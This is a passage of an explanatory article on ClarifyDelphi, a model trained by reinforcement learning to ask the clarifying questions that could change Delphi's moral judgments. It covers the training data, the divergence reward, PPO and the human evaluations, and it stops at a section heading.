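# ClarifyDelphi: teaching a model to ask the question that could change a moral judgment

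## Delphi and the problem of missing context, 2020 to 2022

Lying to a friend is wrong in general, but a lie that protects the friend's life may be acceptable. ClarifyDelphi is a question generator that takes a short description of an act, such as "lying to a friend", and asks for the missing fact most likely to change the moral verdict. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding questions whose possible answers make the verdicts of an older model, Delphi, diverge.

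ClarifyDelphi depends on Delphi for the first verdict on an act, the training signal for the questions, and the revised verdict after a user answers.

### How Delphi works

Delphi is an open-source language model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021. It predicts how people in the United States would judge everyday acts. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the project as descriptive, meaning that the model should reproduce people's moral judgments, and the team does not vouch for those judgments being right. The method goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a theorist could find the patterns in common moral opinion by putting many cases to many people.

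Delphi's training data is the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.67 million examples from five existing datasets. About 87% of it comes from Social-Chem-101, which draws 104,000 everyday situations from two Reddit forums ("Am I the Asshole?" and "Confessions"), the advice column Dear Abby and a corpus of short stories. Crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, each pairing a judgment ("it's rude") with an action ("running the blender at 5am"). Moral Stories adds 144,000 examples from short narratives in which a character pursues a goal by moral or immoral means. The rest comes from ETHICS, which contains plain cases on which people hardly disagree; the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a set of online posts annotated for offensiveness and bias; and SCRUPLES, which pairs situations for comparison.

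Delphi's 1.7 million training examples came from far fewer separate human judgments. The team used templates to turn one rule of thumb into several examples: the action alone, the action as a question, and the action with the situation that prompted it. Some of these variations taught Delphi about context. In the Moral Stories portion, for example, "Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags" appears alone, then with the information that Mike has failed a big test and is frustrated, then with his wish to work off the frustration.

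In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe the annotators as primarily educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The team had no direct access to them and took the demographic details from the source datasets' papers, where those papers gave any. Delphi's verdicts reflect that group's opinions and may be wrong about customs from elsewhere. For instance, Delphi calls eating with the left hand in India "normal", although people there consider it unclean.

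Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters that takes text as input and produces text as output. Four researchers, three of whom also worked on Delphi, had already trained T5-11B further on a suite of commonsense reasoning benchmarks and called the result UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues started from UNICORN because moral judgment often requires ordinary knowledge of the world. For example, recognizing that it is wrong to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing that live wires are dangerous. The commonsense training made little difference, however, as a version of T5-11B trained directly on the Norm Bank without it scored within half a percentage point of Delphi.

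A user types in a situation, and Delphi returns a class and a short free-text judgment such as "it's rude" or "it's dangerous". The classes are bad, ok and good, where ok covers acts that people leave to individual discretion. (In a second mode, the user types a moral statement and Delphi agrees or disagrees with it.) A language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next, so the output contains more than the winning class. Pyatkin and colleagues take the probabilities of the three tokens that stand for the classes and divide each by their sum. For a situation *s*,

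P(bad | *s*) = p(bad) / [p(bad) + p(ok) + p(good)],

and likewise for ok and good. The verdict is the class with the highest value. Suppose, for illustration, that an act gets 0.7 for bad, 0.2 for ok and 0.1 for good, and that after an added fact the values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The verdict is still bad, but the fact plainly mattered, and only the probabilities reveal it.

### How well Delphi predicted people's judgments

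Delphi's headline result is 92.8% agreement with crowdworkers on held-out items from the Norm Bank. This matches the average of two scores in the 2021 paper, 91.2% for situations and 94.3% for moral statements. For both scores, three human raters per item decided by majority vote whether Delphi's free-text judgment was plausible.

Delphi does less well on the three-class verdict, matching the annotators' label 80.4% of the time, compared with 40.6% for always choosing the most common class. When Jiang and colleagues merged "ok" and "good" into one class, accuracy rose to 93.5%, so about two thirds of the errors confused those two labels. The team regards the boundary between them as blurred anyway. For example, eating apples is a good thing to do, but Delphi labels it "ok". This is a fair defence of Delphi on its own, but ClarifyDelphi uses the probabilities of all three classes, so the blurred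 boundary affects it too.

GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with thirty. The second score is the better comparison with Delphi's 92.8%, which rests on human ratings, because the first rests on automatic scoring of class labels. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-3.5 at 79.4% and GPT-4 at 79.5%, both without examples. Delphi had trained on some 1.4 million items of the same kind as the test items, while the other models had seen thirty at most. The results showed that a specialised model could beat the general models of 2020 to 2023 at predicting these annotators' judgments, but they don't cover the general models released since.

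A smaller test measured more directly how Delphi handles context. The team wrote 259 situations by hand, starting from a simple act and adding or changing circumstances step by step. According to Delphi, killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. Its verdict on ignoring a friend's phone call changed from rude to acceptable if the two had just had a fight. Delphi gave the right verdict on 88.7% of these situations. GPT-3 was right on 75.4% with three examples in its prompt and 72.6% with thirty, and its default judgment tended to stay the same as circumstances were added. For example, both models gave a negative verdict on mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi's changed when the person lived in the middle of nowhere.

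The journal version also uses this test to measure how Delphi's judgment shifted when context was added to a simple act. It shifted in the same direction as people's judgment in 100% of cases. When the size of the shift also had to match, agreement fell to 74.5%, so in about a quarter of cases Delphi's judgment moved the right way but too far or not far enough. The test is small, and the people who created it also created Delphi. Still, the result fits their finding that training on acts in context helped more than training on a larger number of bare acts. They trained a smaller model on two slices of the Norm Bank, one with only bare acts and one that mixed bare acts with acts in context. The mixed slice produced the more accurate model, 89.7% against 87.1%, although it was only a seventh the size of the other slice.

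### Defeasible inference and δ-Social

Philosophers and logicians call a conclusion defeasible if a further fact could overturn it. For example, if we know only that Tweety is a bird, we can conclude that Tweety flies, but we withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic does not allow this, because adding premises never makes a valid conclusion invalid. From about 1980, researchers in artificial intelligence developed logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn in this way.

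Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) brought the idea to language models in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*. Their definition has three parts: a premise, a hypothesis that someone might infer from it, and an update, which is a further fact consistent with the premise. The hypothesis is defeasible if some update would make a person think it less likely to be true. Such an update is a weakener, and one that makes the hypothesis seem more likely is a strengthener. For example, if a drinking glass fell, it probably broke, but the fact that it landed on a pile of laundry would be a weakener.

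The definition concerns degrees of belief, so a weakener might make a person only slightly less sure of a judgment they still hold. A judgment flip is stronger because it changes the verdict from one class to another.

The team built δ-Social, the social norms part of a three-part dataset called δ-NLI. They took about 10,000 norms from Social-Chem-101 and showed each to five crowdworkers. The norm serves as the hypothesis, with no premise. Each worker wrote one sentence supporting the norm (a strengthener), as if continuing it with "especially if...", and one undermining it (a weakener), as if continuing it with "unless...". For "You should help your family with funeral expenses", the strengthener was that the family had asked for a contribution, and the weakener was that "you are not financially stable". δ-Social contains roughly 49,000 strengtheners and 46,000 weakeners.

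Other workers then rated the updates without knowing which kind the writer had intended. They correctly identified 90.1% of the strengtheners and 84.6% of the weakeners, which suggests that people largely agree on whether a fact strengthens or weakens a norm, though slightly less when it weakens one. Rudinger and colleagues warn that the norms and updates are subjective and often depend on culture. They add that people asked to write such sentences tend to give the first few answers that come to mind, so δ-Social covers only some of the exceptions to a norm.

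The team set models two tasks with this material. The first was to label an update as a strengthener or weakener. RoBERTa, a mid-sized language model of the time, reached 86.2% on δ-Social, close to the human 87.6%. A version that saw only the update, without the norm, still scored 71.6%, so many answers could be guessed from the update's wording alone. The second task was to write an update of a given kind. The best model, GPT2-XL, wrote updates that had the intended effect 68% of the time, compared with 87% for people. In 2020, then, models were nearly as good as people at recognising that a fact matters, but much worse at thinking of one.

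In follow-up work, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021) had a model first draw a graph of the influences at work in a situation, then use the graph to decide whether a given update strengthened or weakened the hypothesis. The method, described in *Think about it! Improving defeasible reasoning by first modeling the question scenario*, helped on δ-Social and the two companion datasets, but it did not generate the updates itself.

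### When people think a rule may be broken

Pyatkin and colleagues say they were inspired by cognitive science research on how people decide that a moral rule does not apply. They cite Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022) on flexibility in moral cognition, Levine and colleagues (2020) on universalization, and Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) on cutting in line. Universalization means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. The act is permissible if things would go well.

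In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) chose the rule about waiting in line because almost everyone accepts it and can think of exceptions. A deli customer who drops a spoon can probably get a new one without queuing again. Someone who wants a glass of tap water can usually go to the front, but someone who wants a soda cannot, even if serving the soda takes no longer, so delay alone doesn't explain the difference.

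The authors propose that people follow the rule against cutting in line by quick habit and use slower reasoning to find exceptions. They may weigh the outcomes, or ask whether everyone concerned could agree to allow the act, and universalization is one way of asking that. To study this, the authors gave participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk 25 short scenarios set in a deli, at an airport security check and outside a bathroom, and kept the answers of 301 people. Participants judged whether cutting in line was acceptable. They also estimated how long the cutter would hold up the line, how much the cutter would gain, how much the others would lose, and what would happen if people could always cut in for that reason.

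Each of those measures concerns a fact that the phrase "cutting in line" leaves out. Someone judging the phrase would want to know why the cutter was in a hurry and how long it would take. The study thus supports ClarifyDelphi's premise that an outsider could often think to ask about the facts that justify an exception, but it does not show that a model can learn to identify them.

### Judging without asking

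Delphi handles context quite well when the description includes it, as the bear and lawn examples show. Pyatkin and colleagues' complaint that its verdicts come "in isolation, without any knowledge of surrounding context" is too strong if taken literally, but it holds for facts that the user leaves out. For example, offering someone a cup of coffee is kind by default, but irresponsible if that person is a toddler. A user who types only "offering someone a cup of coffee" gets a verdict on those words, and nothing in the exchange prompts them to mention the child's age.

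The public demonstration of Delphi had received more than four million queries by the time the team revised its 2021 paper, and in each one the user chose what to mention. Models that write weakeners, like those of Rudinger and colleagues, can list facts that would change the verdict if they were true, but only someone who knows the situation can say which of them are. Delphi cannot find out, because it judges only the description it is given and never asks questions.

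## How ClarifyDelphi learned what to ask, 2022

ClarifyDelphi asks the clarifying question that Delphi leaves out. Pyatkin and colleagues use the example of offering someone a cup of coffee to show what makes one question better than another. A listener could ask "Who did you offer it to?" or "When did you offer it?" Both questions would bring out a missing fact, but the first is more useful because it could reveal that the coffee went to a toddler, whereas the time of day would make little difference to the moral judgment.

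The team used Delphi to identify questions whose answers could change a moral judgment. During training, one model writes a question, another writes two opposing answers to it, and Delphi judges the act once with each answer. The further apart the two judgments are, the higher the reward for the question.

### The training data, δ-Clarify

The question model needed examples of clarification questions before reinforcement learning could start. The team showed each of 6,425 situations to five crowdworkers, who each wrote one question, for a total of about 32,000. The 145 workers were all in the United States and had passed a paid qualification round. Their questions make up the gold part of δ-Clarify.

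The team asked the workers to imagine that a friend or colleague had come to them with the situation and that they had to decide whether it was ok. Above all, they were to ask questions whose answers might change their judgment. For "I married my sister's friend", the example question was "What does your sister think about this?", because she might be fine with it or very upset.

The team also ruled out several kinds of question:

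- Judgmental or leading questions, such as "Is that a moral thing to do?"
- Advice in the form of a question, such as asking someone who wants a pet whether they have considered a plant.
- Questions that assume facts the situation does not mention.

The team told workers to ask yes/no questions only if they could think of nothing else, but its own example question for "sleeping with someone's partner" was whether that person was in an open relationship. Some situations have no good question. No answer would make "trying to poison your child" acceptable, for example, so workers wrote the best question they could and ticked a box to say it was hard. The gold data therefore includes some questions whose answers could hardly change a verdict.

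The gold questions have no answers, so the team could not use them to train a model to answer. The strengtheners and weakeners in δ-Social are facts that could serve as answers, but they had no questions, so the team had GPT-3 write them. For example, if the norm is that you should help your family with funeral expenses and the weakener is that you are not financially stable, a suitable question would be "What is your financial situation?" This method produced about 80,000 items, the silver part of δ-Clarify, each with a situation, a question, an answer and a label for whether the answer strengthens or weakens the judgment.

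### From one question to two verdicts

The question model is T5-large, a 770-million-parameter relative of the model underlying Delphi. The team first trained it on the gold data to produce a question when given a situation. It learned to imitate the crowdworkers, but this training treated their best and weakest questions alike, so for the coffee example it might ask either who or when.

The team trained the answer model, a second T5-large, on 77,000 silver items and about 4,000 further examples in which GPT-3 had written a "good" and a "bad" answer to the same question. For example, when the situation was learning how to take a joke and the question was what the joke was, the answers were a lighthearted joke among friends and an offensive one. The team used Delphi's verdicts to decide which answer was the weakener.

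The answer model's input consists of Delphi's judgment of the bare situation, the situation itself, the question, and the word "weakener" or "strengthener". The judgment is included because it determines which way a weakener pushes. A weakener makes offering coffee, which is kind by default, look worse and lying to a friend, which is wrong by default, look better. The model runs twice for each question, once with each word. It might answer "Who did you offer it to?" with "a toddler" as the weakener and "a tired colleague" as the strengthener.

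Some answers are useless because they repeat the situation or contradict it. For example, if someone offered a cup of coffee and the question is what they offered, "a cup of coffee" adds nothing and "I offered tea" changes the act being judged. To filter these out, the team used an existing language model that classifies whether one text follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the answers that did neither.

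In the released code, the filter replaces a rejected answer with a blank but keeps the question. If it rejects both answers, Delphi judges the same sentence twice, so the divergence is zero and the question gets the lowest possible score. If it rejects one, Delphi compares the remaining answer with roughly the situation alone, so a question can still get a high reward with a single usable answer.

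Delphi takes a short description of an act, so a third T5 model combines the situation, question and answer into one phrase, such as "offering a cup of coffee to a toddler". In one of the team's examples, the situation is stealing money from your parents, the question is how, and the result is "stealing money from your parents by stealing it from their wallet". The answer makes sense only with its question, so the model has to reword it as part of the description. If the decisive detail is lost in the process, Delphi's judgment cannot reflect it.

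Delphi then gives each of the two fused phrases a probability for bad, ok and good. According to the paper, the Delphi used to train ClarifyDelphi is a T5-large version, about a fourteenth the size of the main model, so Jiang and colleagues' headline accuracy does not apply to it. The released code does not quite match the paper, because it can load either version and its reward function defaults to the larger one.

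### The defeasibility reward

The reward is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two verdicts. Let P be Delphi's probabilities after the weakener and Q its probabilities after the strengthener. Their average is M = ½(P + Q), and

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another:

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / M(x)],

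where the sum runs over the three classes. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD is measured in bits. It is 0 when the two verdicts are identical and 1 when they have no class in common.

Suppose that Delphi gives (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) for bad, ok and good when the coffee goes to a toddler, and (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) when it goes to a tired colleague. The average M is (0.45, 0.225, 0.325). Then

KL(P‖M) = 0.80 log₂(0.80/0.45) + 0.15 log₂(0.15/0.225) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.325) ≈ 0.664 − 0.088 − 0.135 ≈ 0.44.

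KL(Q‖M) is also about 0.44, and so is the JSD, the average of the two divergences. The table compares this with the result for the question about time. All the table's answers and probabilities are invented for illustration.

| | "Who did you offer it to?" | "When did you offer it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Weakener | a toddler | late in the evening |
| Strengthener | a tired colleague | in the morning |
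| Verdict after weakener (bad, ok, good) | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Verdict after strengthener (bad, ok, good) | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.55, 0.35 |
| JSD | 0.44 bits | 0.002 bits |
| Normalized reward | 1.33 | −0.45 |

The last row shows the reward on the scale used in training. Every JSD is zero or more, so on the raw scale even a pointless question would never score below zero. The code therefore subtracts the average JSD of questions from the starting model and divides by their standard deviation. With the constants stored in the released code, the formula is

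normalized reward = 4.07 × JSD − 0.46.

These constants imply an average JSD of about 0.11 bits and a standard deviation of about 0.25. Because JSD cannot be negative, such a wide spread around a low average means that most of the starting model's questions barely shifted Delphi's verdict, while a few shifted it a lot.

The reward treats all differences between classes alike, so a move from ok to good counts as much as an equal move from bad to good. If one answer gave (0.10, 0.70, 0.20) and the other (0.10, 0.20, 0.70), the JSD would be about 0.21 bits, nearly twice the starting average, although both verdicts are favorable. Delphi often confuses ok with good, so some of the reward probably goes to questions that only shift its verdict between those two classes.

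The reward also doesn't depend on the direction of the change, because the JSD is the same whichever verdict comes first. If the answer model wrote a "weakener" that actually strengthened the judgment, the question could still score well, as long as the other answer led to a very different verdict. This is sensible for finding questions that matter, since a large gap is informative either way, but the reward doesn't correct the answer model when it mislabels an answer.

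### Training with PPO

The team then trained the question model to earn more of this reward. In each step, the model writes one question for each of 64 situations, and the other models score each question. A value model, also built on T5-large, estimates the reward after each token of the question. Training makes the question's tokens more likely if the final score is higher than the estimate, and less likely if it is lower.

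A few lucky scores could change the model too much at once. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this problem by limiting what a single update can gain. Let r be the probability that the updated model gives a token, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the question, and let A be the advantage, meaning how far the result beat the estimate. PPO maximizes the average of

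min[ r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ],

where "clip" holds r within the stated range. ClarifyDelphi's code sets ε to 0.2. If a token did better than expected, the model gains by making it up to 20% more likely, but gains nothing from going further in that update. Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where acting at random scores 0 and the best run scores 1. The clipped method averaged 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random.

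Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. A question model that cared only about the reward might drift towards odd wording that happens to draw extreme answers from the answer model. To discourage this, the team kept a frozen copy of the starting model and subtracted a penalty when the two models disagreed about how likely a question was:

total reward = normalized reward − 0.15 × ln[π(q | s) / π₀(q | s)].

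Here π(q | s) is the probability that the current model asks question q about situation s, and π₀(q | s) is the starting model's probability for the same question. If the current model had become ten times as likely to ask "Who did you offer it to?", the penalty would be about 0.35 and the total would fall from 1.33 to 0.99, still well above zero. A question with a normalized reward of 0.2 would end up below zero after the same tenfold rise. Training therefore favors moving away from the crowdworkers' habits only where Delphi's verdicts diverge enough to outweigh the penalty. The code has a setting meant to adjust the 0.15 multiplier during training, but its two options are swapped, so by default the number stays fixed.

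Training ran for 6,000 steps of 64 questions each and took about two days on four graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each. The models scored 384,000 questions in total, more than ten times the number that the crowdworkers wrote. No person rated any of them, which kept costs down, but the question model could learn any systematic mistake made by Delphi, the answer model, the filter or the fusion model. The most obvious failure, in which the answer model gave the same text for both answers, occurred for only about 0.05% of questions.

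### Asking a user

Once trained, the question model takes only the situation as input. The answer model and the filter are no longer used, because a real person now replies. The fusion model adds the reply to the situation, and Delphi outputs a judgment of the longer description. The question model can then generate another question from that description.

For "daydreaming sometimes", ClarifyDelphi asks what the person daydreams about. If the answer is a vacation, it asks what kind of vacation they are planning. For money stolen from a parent's wallet, it asks how much. Its follow-up questions are sometimes less apt. When someone gets cold feet before a wedding because they have known their partner for only a month, it asks for their relationship status, which is already fairly clear.

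The team stops the exchange after three turns. After that, the fusion model starts to deteriorate, and the questions become less relevant and more repetitive. Pyatkin and colleagues also found that the first two questions generally brought out the most important missing facts. The limit might matter more in complicated cases where several facts interact, since each new reply has to fit into a single phrase that keeps getting longer.

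During training, each reward depends on the two answers to the current question, so a question earns no extra reward for leading to a better one. When a fact takes two steps to uncover, ClarifyDelphi relies on the first question being worth asking on its own.

### When the decisive answer is unlikely

An older way to choose questions takes into account how likely each answer is. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, studied technical help forums, where people often ask the author of a post for missing details. They ranked questions by the expected value of perfect information, a measure from decision theory. For a post *p* and a question *q*,

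EVPI(q | p) = Σ P(a | p, q) · U(p + a).

The sum runs over the possible answers *a*. P is the probability of getting that answer, and U is the usefulness of the post once it includes the answer.

Their example is a user of the Ubuntu operating system who wants help configuring environment variables. Asking which version of Ubuntu the user has is useful, because the user can answer and the answer will probably help. Asking about the make of the wifi card is unlikely to help, whatever the answer. Asking whether the user is running one exact version of the system on one exact kind of processor is also a mistake, because the answer will probably be "no", which gives very little information, even though a "yes" would give a lot.

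Rao and Daumé tested their method on 500 posts, each with ten candidate questions. In 27.7% of cases, its top choice was a question that at least one of two experts had called the best, compared with 25.2% for a similar neural network that did not compute an expected value and 17.5% for a random choice. When they removed the question originally asked about each post from the candidates, the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant. The experiment is only modest evidence that ranking by expected value finds better questions. The argument for weighting answers by their probability comes mainly from decision theory.

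ClarifyDelphi's reward has no such weights. It compares one weakening answer with one strengthening answer and counts the full gap between them, however rare either might be. Return to the coffee, and suppose the choice is between these two questions:

- **"What did you put in it?"** The strengthener is "milk" and the weakener is "sleeping pills". The two verdicts diverge by 0.80 bits, but only one offer in a thousand involves sleeping pills.
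- **"Did they want any?"** The strengthener is "yes" and the weakener is "no, they had asked me to stop offering". The two verdicts diverge by 0.30 bits, and one offer in ten is unwanted in this way.

ClarifyDelphi's reward is higher for the question about ingredients (0.80) than for the question about wanting coffee (0.30). Suppose that an answer is useful to the extent that it moves Delphi's verdict away from the one on the bare situation, and that strengtheners do not move it at all. A question's expected value is then its reward multiplied by the probability of an answer that moves the verdict. The question about ingredients is worth only 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.0008 bits, because almost everyone will answer "milk", which leaves the verdict unchanged. The question about wanting coffee is worth 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 bits, nearly forty times as much.

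The answer model gives some protection against this. It learned mostly from the exceptions in δ-Social, which tend to be familiar ones. The code also limits it to its more probable words, which makes bizarre answers rarer. But an exception that is easy to think of may still be rare in life. For example, offering someone coffee is kind unless that person is a toddler, but very few people offer coffee to toddlers.

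Asking about rare answers may still be worthwhile, because a question takes the user a few seconds and approving of drugged coffee would be a much worse mistake than approving of unwanted coffee. An expected value can account for this by giving the worse mistake more weight in U. ClarifyDelphi's reward cannot, because it includes neither the probability of an answer nor the severity of a wrong verdict. With only three turns available, a question about a remote possibility may also replace one whose answer would have changed the verdict.

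## What the 2023 evaluation found

Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues presented *Reinforced Clarification Question Generation with Defeasibility Rewards* (2022) at the 2023 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. To test whether the reward had produced better questions, they compared ClarifyDelphi with five simpler methods. Each method wrote one question for each of 500 test situations from δ-Clarify, and crowdworkers rated the questions. Raters could think of an answer that would change their verdict for fewer than half of ClarifyDelphi's questions, but this was a larger share than for any other method.

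### The five simpler methods

One baseline is the question model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Comparing it with ClarifyDelphi shows what the reward added.

The other four use a variant of the question model that takes an opening word along with the situation, so the team could have it write, for example, a "who" or a "did" question. Three of the four generate questions with 14 different openings and then pick one. The relevance classifier picks the question it scores as most likely to belong to the situation. The team trained it to tell the workers' questions about a situation from similarly worded questions about other situations, so it could not succeed just by matching words.

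The pipeline uses ClarifyDelphi's reward at inference time to choose a question. It scores all 14 candidates and picks the one with the highest JSD, which takes two verdicts per candidate, or 28 per question asked. ClarifyDelphi needs no verdicts at this stage because its training has already shaped which questions it writes. The team ran the pipeline with and without the filter that removes answers repeating or contradicting the situation.

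The last method always asks "why", an idea that came from the silver data. In 53% of the situations in that data, GPT-3 had written the same question for a strengthener and a weakener. For example, "What are your kids' ages?" could strengthen the norm that your kids should be your number one priority if they are toddlers, or weaken it if they are adults with families of their own. "Why" was the most common opening among these shared questions.

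### Ratings from people

The team could not score the model's questions just by comparing them with the ones workers had written, because people ask different things about the same situation. Two or more workers wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of situations. For "tipping people decently", all five workers wrote different questions, although three were about the quality of the service. A model could easily write a good question that resembles none of theirs.

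Raters first marked each question for grammar, relevance and informativeness. A question is uninformative if the situation already answers it. For example, if Jason tells his girlfriend he wants a baby, asking who told her is uninformative. The team dropped every question that at least two raters had called irrelevant or uninformative. ClarifyDelphi had the most questions left, and the relevance classifier had the fewest, with 448 of its 500.

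In the second round, raters judged the situation as generally ok or generally not ok. They then said whether they could think of an answer to the question that would change their mind, and whether they could think of one that would make them more certain. The instructions used the example "I took the car from my neighbor", which a rater might call not ok. "Did you ask your neighbor beforehand?" could change that judgment if the answer is yes. "What did you do to the car?" could confirm it if the answer is "I trashed it", but "What color is the car?" could not affect it either way.

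| Method | Both kinds of answer | Verdict-changing answer | Supporting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Always "why" | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Pipeline with filter | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Relevance classifier | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Pipeline without filter | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Raters thought of supporting answers much more easily than verdict-changing ones. When they could think of an answer that would change their mind, they could nearly always think of a supporting one too, so the combined score mostly reflects how often a question could reverse a verdict. Reinforcement learning raised that score from 0.34 to 0.44, or ten more questions in every hundred. Always asking "why" scored 0.37 without using Delphi, a strong baseline for such a simple rule.

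How much of ClarifyDelphi's lead over "why" could be chance? If each of the 500 questions counts as one independent vote, the standard error of the gap is

√[(0.44 × 0.56 + 0.37 × 0.63) / 500] ≈ 0.03.

ClarifyDelphi's lead of 0.07 over always asking "why" is a little over two standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.13. So it is probably better, but perhaps not by much. The evidence that reinforcement learning helped is stronger, since that gap is 0.10, more than three standard errors. Most of the differences among the simpler methods are too small to rank them with confidence.

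This estimate is rough because the paper gives no confidence intervals, no measure of how often raters agreed, and no number of raters per question in the second round. All the methods were tested on the same situations, so comparing them situation by situation would probably reduce the error, but it would be larger if a few unusually strict or lenient raters judged many of the questions. The paper also doesn't say whether questions dropped in the first round count as failures in the second. If they don't, the table slightly overstates the scores of the methods that lost the most questions. Counting dropped questions as failures would then lower the relevance classifier's score from 0.33 to 0.30, for instance, and probably increase ClarifyDelphi's lead over it.

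Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that human evaluations should support the same conclusions when repeated, but that researchers in natural language processing almost never check whether they do. A repeat with new raters could plausibly erase ClarifyDelphi's lead over "why", but would be less likely to erase its lead over the model without reinforcement learning.

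The raters came from the same group of workers who had written the questions in δ-Clarify, so they may have liked questions that resembled their own. But every method in the comparison had learned from the δ-Clarify questions, so this should not favor ClarifyDelphi in particular.

A larger problem is that the ratings, like the reward, give a rare answer as much credit as a common one. Raters only had to decide whether they could think of a suitable answer, not write it down or say how likely it was. With some imagination, even the color of the neighbor's car could excuse taking it, since a rater might imagine mistaking it for their own car of the same color.

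### Delphi's verdicts favor a different method

The team also measured how far Delphi's own verdicts moved when the answer model supplied the answers. On this measure the filtered pipeline came first by a wide margin. (The paper gives no figures for the unfiltered one.)

| Method | Average JSD | Answers that flipped Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with filter | 0.259 | 33% |
| ClarifyDelphi | 0.191 | 25% |
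| Always "why" | 0.159 | 22% |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.144 | 21% |
| Relevance classifier | 0.138 | 21% |

The pipeline was bound to do well here, because it chooses questions by their JSD. But people gave its questions only 0.35, compared with 0.44 for ClarifyDelphi's. Comparing the pipeline with the relevance classifier is a better test of choosing by JSD, since both methods choose from questions with the same 14 openings. Choosing by JSD nearly doubled the effect on Delphi, from 0.138 to 0.259, but raised the human score only from 0.33 to 0.35.

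A likely explanation is that the pipeline often picks a question because of an error in its score. The JSD depends partly on how much a question matters and partly on accidents, such as a strange answer, a clumsy fusion or a word that happens to sway Delphi. Taking the highest of 14 scores favors questions that benefited from such accidents, an effect economists call the winner's curse. If all 14 questions were equally good and their scores differed only by random, normally distributed errors, the top score would still be, on average, about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. If the real differences between questions were as large as the errors, about half of the top question's apparent advantage would be real.

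ClarifyDelphi is less exposed to such accidents because it generates each question without access to its score. Random errors should largely cancel out over the many questions scored in training, though Delphi's consistent errors would not. The penalty for departing from the starting model also kept ClarifyDelphi's questions close to those people would ask.

The unfiltered pipeline's result fits this account. It had the lowest human score, 0.30, below even the model without reinforcement learning, which does no selecting. An answer that contradicts the situation can change the act being judged and so give a poor question a large JSD. Adding the filter raised the human score to 0.35 and also improved the ratings for grammar, relevance and informativeness. Neither this gain nor the unfiltered pipeline's shortfall against the model without reinforcement learning is much more than one and a half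 standard errors, so this is only supporting evidence.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that Delphi's probabilities "are not always perfectly calibrated" and that relying on them too heavily could spread its errors. The size of a shift in these probabilities is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a fact matters to people. Jiang and colleagues' results support this, since added context sometimes moved even the full-sized Delphi's judgment by the wrong amount.

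Calibration is probably not the whole explanation, because the two measures also count different things. Raters chose between ok and not ok, whereas Delphi has a third class, so a move from ok to good can raise the JSD without changing any verdict a rater could give. Raters could also imagine any answer, while Delphi judged only two, so a good question would score badly with Delphi if the answer model missed its best weakener. The pipeline may also have lacked "why", the opening that did best with people among the simpler methods. The paper names only twelve of the 14 openings, and "why" is not among them.

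### How much human data the question model needed

The workers' questions were the expensive part of the training data, so the team tested how many ClarifyDelphi needed. They trained starting models on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of δ-Clarify and ran reinforcement learning from each. The generated questions improved steadily up to 75%, which is about 5,000 situations with five questions each, and hardly at all after that. The team also tried a starting model trained on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text. It produced the least informative questions, presumably because it had learned to ask about things the text already contains.

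These comparisons rest on automatic measures. A question counted as informative if an existing question-answering model found no answer to it in the situation. This measure's correlation with people's informativeness ratings was only 0.31, which Pyatkin and colleagues call moderate. That accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

The measure also has a known flaw. For "exterminating pests on your property", ClarifyDelphi asks "What kind of pests?" The question-answering model would treat this as already answered because the situation mentions pests, but it matters morally whether they are rats or the neighbor's cats. The team's other measure, similarity to the workers' questions, showed the same trend, but a question can score well on it by imitating theirs. Neither measures whether an answer could change a verdict, so they don't show whether 5,000 situations are enough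 for that purpose.

Asking a question first also helped a model write strengtheners and weakeners. The models of Rudinger and colleagues wrote an update directly, while the new version first generates a question about the norm and then answers it. The team scored the answers by word overlap with human-written updates, using the standard measures BLEU and ROUGE-L, which run from 0 to 100. The new method scored 14.18 on BLEU and 34.65 on ROUGE-L. GPT2-XL, the best model from the earlier work, had scored 12.16 and 18.77, and a T5-large model without questions scored 4.22 and 14.94.

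The question probably helps by settling the update's topic before the model starts writing. But word overlap is weak evidence of whether an update has the intended effect. Rudinger and colleagues reported human ratings of this effect. ClarifyDelphi reports none, so it is unclear whether its updates would do better.

### Good and poor questions

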